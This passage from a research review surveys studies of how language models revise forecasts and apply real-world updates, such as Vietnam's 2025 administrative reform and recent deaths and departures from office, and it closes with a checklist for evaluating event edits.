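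He and colleagues' objection also partly applies to this design. The change in the community's forecast covers everything that happened between the question's appearance and the news item, which could be months, while the model saw only one excerpt. When Yuan and colleagues gave the reasoning models all the news items for a question in order, the two larger models' agreement on direction fell to 32.4 and 30.1 per cent. Putting the community's current forecast in the prompt didn't help either.

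### What newer models do

The models in that study were small even for 2025. Later work with larger models gives a clearer picture of the direction in which expectations shift, but researchers still dispute how large the shift should be.

Jhang used everyday scenarios in which people had already marked whether an extra sentence makes a conclusion more or less likely, so the correct direction of each change was known. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but less so if there is a water festival nearby. All 15 model set-ups moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 points. The annotators marked only directions, so Jhang makes no claim about whether these changes were too large or too small.

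The wording of the news also mattered. Introducing the new sentence with "Someone said that", rather than as something the model had learned, reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points in 13 of the 15 set-ups. This is reasonable, since hearsay is weaker evidence. The size of a revision therefore depends on how an event description presents its source, and Hase and colleagues complained that most edits leave the source out.

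*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) compared models with people who had read headlines. The changes in GPT 5.2's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes in people's ratings and were close to them in size. Gemma's correlation was almost as high, at 0.85, but its changes were too small, like those of the model that moves too little in the election example. People's reactions to headlines are not necessarily right, so matching them is a better test of imitation than of good forecasting.

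Market prices are probably a better standard, because traders lose money when they are wrong. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) recorded results from four search services every two days, starting in September 2026, for 150 open questions on prediction markets. It later replayed these results to models in order. The table shows how Gemini 3.8 Flash's revisions compared with the market's.

| What the model kept from earlier dates | Revisions in the market's direction | Size relative to the market's |
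|---|---|---|
| Its last forecast, its reasons and its notes | 59% | 0.76 |
| Its last forecast and its reasons | 59% | 0.83 |
| Nothing | 50% | 1.24 |

The same model's forecasts moved less than the market when it had notes and more when it had none, so moving too little is not a fixed trait of the model. Without memory, the model makes each forecast from scratch, and part of the difference between two forecasts is noise. Yuan and colleagues' models didn't see their earlier forecasts either, so their measured revisions probably contain similar noise.

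Notes can also preserve a mistake. Before a decision by Norway's central bank, all four models in the main test kept writing about softer inflation and lowered their forecasts of a rate rise. The market went up, and the bank raised its rate.

In *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026), models forecast events from January to March 2026 as the news came in day by day. GPT 5.5 revised its forecasts of who would become Nepal's prime minister in the same direction as the betting market, but later. It was ahead of the market on a Portuguese election runoff.

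Models also gain less from news than markets do. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 models forecast the same events at several dates. With access to a news archive, the models' average Brier score improved from 0.670 over the first third of an event's dates to 0.606 over the final third, while the market's improved from 0.597 to 0.438. The models evidently do respond to news, since their scores improved by 0.071 between dates with the most new evidence and by only 0.007 between those with the least.

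Some of the shortfall comes from missing information. Traders can use sources that the archive lacks. Tao and colleagues had a model diagnose the forecasts furthest behind the market, and attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information the models did not have as to information they misinterpreted. The market can also be slow. In one case, review scores above the required threshold were already online, and the models raised their forecasts sharply while the market stayed below 50 per cent. The models were right, but a test that treats the market's move as correct would penalize them.

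All these studies put the news in the prompt, and none trained an event into a model's weights and measured how far its forecasts moved. The causal questions in Zheng and colleagues' ParallelEvents test trained-in events, but the answers are only trends. ELKEN's questions could be used to measure the change in forecasts if the annotators gave a probability with and without the event, instead of accepting anything above 50 per cent. The annotators would have to judge the right size of the change themselves, because invented events have no prediction markets. Real events have them, but a model's training data may already include the outcomes.

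## Testing whether a model uses a real event it knows

If a real event is already in a model's training data, researchers can test whether the model uses what it learned about the event when a question doesn't mention it, though they can't use the event to test forecasts. Tests that put the event in the prompt can't show whether the model would use that knowledge unprompted, because the prompt supplies the event every time.

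*ViAdminShift*, by Phan Binh Nguyen Lam and Nguyen Thai Anh, tests whether models that learned of Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform in ordinary training apply it to the thousands of facts it changed. The test involves no model editing.

### One reform and its official tables

On 1 July 2025 Vietnam cut its provinces and centrally run cities from 63 to 34 and dissolved all its districts, according to *Historic milestone in modern Viet Nam* (2025), a report by the government's news service, VGP. The number of units below the districts fell from 10,035 to 3,321, which the Hanoi Times breaks down into 2,621 communes, 687 wards and 13 special zones. Lam and Anh call all these units wards.

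Every postal address changed. For example, an address in Bến Nghé ward, District 1, Ho Chi Minh City is now in Sài Gòn ward, Ho Chi Minh City, with no district.

This reform has an answer key published by the state, unlike ELKEN's invented events and the fictional future events in ParallelEvents. Lam and Anh used the National Statistics Office's table of old and new wards and checked it against an independently built table, which matched 10,564 of the 10,565 official pairs.

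The full benchmark has 7,995 questions in Vietnamese, but the main results come from a smaller set of questions about 120 old wards. Eighty were in provinces that the reform absorbed into a province with a different name. The other 40 are controls, whose province kept its name. For example, one question is which province Hòa Hiệp commune (Xuyên Mộc district, Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu) belongs to. The right answer is now Ho Chi Minh City, and the outdated one is Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu.

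Each question has three versions:

- the plain question;
- the question with "As of" and a month after the reform in front of it;
- the question with "After the 2025 reorganisation of administrative units" in front of it.

A model counts as knowing the reform if it answers at least half of the 80 changed questions correctly in the third version. An answer is correct only if it names the new province and no other. Lam and Anh also have the old answers, so they can tell outdated answers from other errors.

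### Knowing an update and using it by default

Of the 67 models, 20 passed the test for knowledge of the reform. The true number may be higher, because three others were left out for returning too many empty answers, and two of those would otherwise have passed. Only one of the 26 models that ran on local hardware passed.

When asked plainly, 14 of the 20 models named only the new province for at most 11 per cent of the 80 wards. The other six did so for 24 to 55 per cent. The highest score came from Muse-Glimmer-30B, which was helped by a built-in prompt that states the date. When the question included a date, models often answered according to the new map. Six models then answered every question correctly, and eight did so when the question named the reform.

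These models therefore know the update but don't use it by default. This matters for event editing because someone who tests only plain questions would conclude that most of the 20 models had never learned of the reform, while someone who always names the reform would conclude that they were up to date. A user who types in an old address would still get the old province from most of them.

The 11 per cent figure makes some models look worse than they are. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the new province alone in only 2 per cent of its answers, but mentioned it in 86 per cent, usually after the old one. Its users would at least learn that something had changed. GPT-5.5 gave only the old province every time, even though it had the current date.

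A plain question can also be ambiguous. Xuyên Mộc district no longer exists, so a question that names it could be about the old map, which would make the old province a fair answer. Lam and Anh tested this by asking about wards under their current names, without a district. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then gave the new province first 85 to 93 per cent of the time, so their earlier answers probably referred to the old map. Ambiguity can't explain why DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82 per cent of the ward names that had also existed before the reform, or why Claude Haiku 5.5 did so for 49 per cent.

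When Lam and Anh left the old province out of the question and named only the ward and district, 19 of the 20 models answered with the new province alone at most 11 per cent of the time, so the models were not just copying the old province from the question.

Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) found the same preference for older facts in four smaller models, but far less often (*Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*). They used 8,746 changes of office holder, such as a new chief executive or head coach. When a model could produce the newer name, it still favoured the older one in 4 to 10 per cent of cases. Adding a date to the question restored the newer name in 61 to 81 per cent of those cases.

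The two studies measure different things, since Hossain and colleagues compared the probabilities of two supplied names while Lam and Anh scored written answers. The age of the change may matter too. The changes Hossain and colleagues tested go back to 2010, so many of the newer names had years to accumulate in the training text. The Vietnamese reform was recent, and almost everything written about these wards uses the old map. Lam and Anh didn't measure training data, so this explanation is a guess.

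### Ruling out guesses

Naming the reform in a question reveals that something changed, so a model with no knowledge of the reform could still guess that a province merged with a larger neighbour. Some models seem to have done this. MiniMax-M3, which didn't pass the knowledge test, went from 0 to 43 per cent correct when the question named the reform. Two MiMo models rose to about 20 per cent. With only a date in the question, all three stayed between 1 and 8 per cent.

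Lam and Anh therefore treat how much a date improves a model's score as the better measure of what the model knows but doesn't use. The result for MiniMax-M3 also suggests that the 50 per cent threshold is rather low. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 60 per cent with the reform named, but part of that score may come from guessing.

A test with only changed facts would miss the opposite mistake, which is changing an answer that should stay the same. The control wards revealed this mistake in Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3. Both models know about the reform, but adding a date or naming the reform lowered their accuracy on the controls by 18 to 21 percentage points because they moved wards into a neighbouring province.

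The full benchmark has stricter controls, where neither the ward nor the province changed. Seven small models that didn't know about the reform got 73 to 91 per cent of these right, but at most 1 per cent of the questions where both had changed. A model can often answer a control question by repeating the ward's name from the question, so the difference is less informative than it looks.

The scores for individual models are rough, so small differences between them mean little. The 80 changed wards come from only 24 old provinces, and most results are from a single run. When Lam and Anh repeated some runs, overall rates varied by up to 10 points, and adding the instruction "you are a helpful assistant" changed some results by up to 45 points. But naming the reform raised accuracy by at least 48 points for 19 of the 20 models, which is too much for this kind of noise to explain.

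### The new province and the new ward

Models answered questions about the reform's outline much more accurately than questions about its details. GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each named the successor of all 29 absorbed provinces without any hint. When a question named the reform and asked which new ward had replaced an old one, their answers were correct 40, 65 and 46 per cent of the time, respectively. Four other models gave the correct new province for 68 to 84 per cent of wards but the correct new ward for at most 4 per cent.

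Lam and Anh present this as a test of whether a model can infer local facts from the headline, which is a fair description for provinces. A model that knows a ward was in Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu, and that Bà Rịa–Vũng Tàu is now part of Ho Chi Minh City, can work out the ward's new province. But nothing in the headline implies that Bến Nghé would become part of a ward named Sài Gòn, so a model has to have read that somewhere. The low ward scores therefore reflect missing information more than failed reasoning, and an editor could fix them only by supplying the table.

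### Where the date goes

Many systems tell a model today's date in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Lam and Anh tested whether this works as well as putting the date in the question. They planned these tests only after seeing the main results. The table shows how often models gave only the old province for the 80 absorbed wards in the version that leaves out the province. Reasoning was switched off except for some models in the first row.

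| Where the model gets the date | Answers with only the old province |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 78–100% |
| Today's date in the system prompt | 68–100% for 10 of 12 models |
| An earlier message or the result of a date tool | 69–99% |
| "As of" and the date in the question | 10–86% for seven of eight models, 1% for the other |

The date helped most when it was in the question. This difference was clearer with reasoning on. Seven of eight models then never answered with the old province alone when the question contained "as of" and the date, but with today's date in the system prompt instead, GPT-6 and Kimi-K3 still did so 70 to 78 per cent of the time. A tool that looks up the date did not help. Five of six models never used it, and the sixth used it for 29 per cent of the questions and gave the old province each time.

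Lam and Anh suggest that a model treats a date in the system prompt as the current date, and a date in the question as the period being asked about. This seems plausible, and van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*. A date in the system prompt changed the year that models gave when asked directly in 94.6 per cent of cases. They also inferred the year from the model's choice of tense, by checking whether it continued "In 2024 there" with "was" or "will". The same prompts changed the inferred year in only 1.7 per cent of cases, so telling a model the date evidently doesn't update everything that depends on it.

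In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how a year in the question affects a model's internal processing. In "In 2020, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", the year changes the model's internal representation of Ronaldo so that it favours Juventus over Real Madrid. The model also uses the year directly when it processes the last word of the prompt. A date in the system prompt also comes before the name, so it could in principle have both effects. The study therefore doesn't explain why putting the date there works less well.

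### Old and new reports side by side

A system that retrieves text will often find reports from both before and after an event. Lam and Anh tested this with passages from Wikipedia and with short passages they generated from the official tables. With only a new passage, the seven small models that didn't know the reform gave outdated answers to 2 to 19 per cent of the questions. Adding an old passage raised this to 14 to 30 per cent. Stating the date of each passage improved accuracy by at most four points.

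Five models that knew about the reform gave outdated answers to at most 5 per cent of the same questions. Knowing about an event may help a model choose between conflicting reports, but these five also differ from the others in size or maker, so the comparison can't show this.

Part of the harm could come from having more text in the prompt. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) rules this out for a different set of facts by keeping the amount of text the same. Qwen2.5 answered all 74 questions correctly when the new fact appeared with an unrelated one, but only 33 when it appeared with an obsolete version of itself, even though the prompt indicated which statement was newer. Qwen3's accuracy fell only to 88 per cent, so newer models may handle obsolete facts better.

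### Tasks that don't mention the change

Every question in ViAdminShift is about the fact that changed, but in everyday use, a change often matters to a request about something else. *BLINDTOCHANGE* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) tests such requests using 2,078 deaths and 751 departures from office between February and June 2026. These all happened after the models' reported training cutoffs, so the models had to search the web to find them. Like ViAdminShift, the study does not edit any models.

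Each event has a direct question and an indirect one. For example, Anne Hidalgo stopped being mayor of Paris in March 2026. The direct question is whether she is currently mayor. In the indirect one, the organisers of a summit on the "15-minute city" ask which leaders of major European capitals they should contact to sign a pledge on behalf of their cities. Hidalgo would have been an obvious choice before she left office. The model fails if it recommends her as someone who can still sign for Paris.

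A model might omit her without knowing that she had left. To limit this, Phukan and colleagues first asked each model the indirect question three times with search off, and kept the question only if the model recommended the person every time. The table shows accuracy with each company's own search tool and a high reasoning setting.

| Model | Deaths, direct | Deaths, indirect | Offices, direct | Offices, indirect |
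|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 69.0% | 96.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 92.0% | 98.5% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 100.0% | 72.5% | 99.0% | 83.0% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 86.0% | 34.5% | 89.6% | 72.2% |
| GLM-5.1 | 98.5% | 64.5% | 91.0% | 74.5% |

The models could nearly always find a death when asked about it, but several still recommended dead people for juries and guest lectures. The median gap between direct and indirect questions was 27.5 points for deaths and 15 for offices. At a low reasoning setting, the gaps were 40.5 and 18.7 points. Phukan and colleagues suggest that models are more inclined to check who holds an office because office holders change routinely.

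Most failures happened because the models didn't check. Phukan and colleagues also ran the models with a shared search tool so that they could see every search. In 13 of 15 combinations of model and setting, at least three-quarters of the failures on deaths involved no search that could have revealed the death. Claude Opus 4.7 ran no search for 23 per cent of these requests, even at the high setting. When it searched at least twice, it was right 78 per cent of the time, close to the other models.

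In another failure, DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched for whether the film director Alexander Kluge, who had died in March, was "still active". It found that his production company was active and recommended him. GLM-5.1 found a report of the quarterback Craig Morton's death but still named him as a strong candidate to help with a museum exhibit.

The indirect scores may be too high, because a model with search on can find other suitable people and leave out the dead person without learning of the death. The check with search switched off doesn't cover this. Adding similar requests about people who are still alive would show how often models leave out an obvious candidate for reasons other than a death. The unchanged provinces in ViAdminShift serve a similar purpose. However, the test is harder than ordinary use in one respect, because it keeps only requests where the model was sure to name the wrong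 person first.

### The same test on trained-in updates

The idea of pairing direct and indirect questions comes from an earlier study that did change the models. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) invented 1,000 updates about real people, companies and places, such as the Edinburgh International Science Festival giving up all private sponsorship. They generated five news articles about each update and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on these articles along with real news. With their best method, the models picked the right update from four options 61 and 71 per cent of the time. Adding the old fact to the wrong options lowered these scores to 45 and 35 per cent.

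They also wrote 60 indirect questions about updates that both models had got right in multiple choice. One question was which events the firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, and a model that names the festival is relying on the old fact. At most 3 per cent of the answers reflected the new fact, and 78 to 85 per cent reflected the old one. The rest didn't mention the subject. Phukan and colleagues would have counted those answers as correct, which would put the scores at 15 to 22 per cent. The models still relied on the old fact in about a quarter of their answers when the prompt included the right article.

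This evidence is limited to sixty questions and two small models from 2024, and later training methods, such as those that teach a model an event's consequences, might do much better. Phukan and colleagues describe a newer benchmark, IMPRINTBENCH, in which Kalra and colleagues compare updates written into the weights with updates given in the prompt. Some of its questions depend on an update without naming it, so the model must recognize from the timing or topic that the update applies. No single method succeeded at all six abilities the benchmark tests.

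### A checklist for judging an event edit

Together with a few smaller studies, these results suggest what a test of an event edit should include.

1. Ask each question plainly first, then with a date, then with the event named, and report the three scores separately.
2. Keep the old answer to every changed question, and count how often the model gives it alone or alongside the new one. Also ask the model whether the old fact is true. In *The Future of Facts* (2026), models that had learned a new answer and gave it when asked still confirmed the old one as correct.
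3. Put the same questions to a model that never learned of the event, to see how far guessing gets it.
4. Include facts that the event leaves alone, both close to it and further away. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found that an update could turn right answers wrong up to five links away from the changed fact.
5. Score consequences that a model can work out separately from details that someone has to supply, such as the name of a new ward.
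6. Ask about the time before the event as well. In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), methods that edit weights scored at most 0.303 out of 1 on facts that held in an earlier period, while the paper's own training method reached 0.954. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *Engram Injection*, trained dated facts into added weights in a small model, which then got none of 62 pairs of before-and-after questions right. With the dated records in its prompt, the same model got all 62.
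7. Add tasks where the event matters but the request doesn't mention it, and pair each with a direct question. If the system retrieves text, leave the old reports in its store.
8. Fix the date that the model sees, and report where it appears and whether reasoning was on. Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, found that changing only the date in the system prompt moved scores by up to 14 per cent on mathematics problems, where the date should make no difference.
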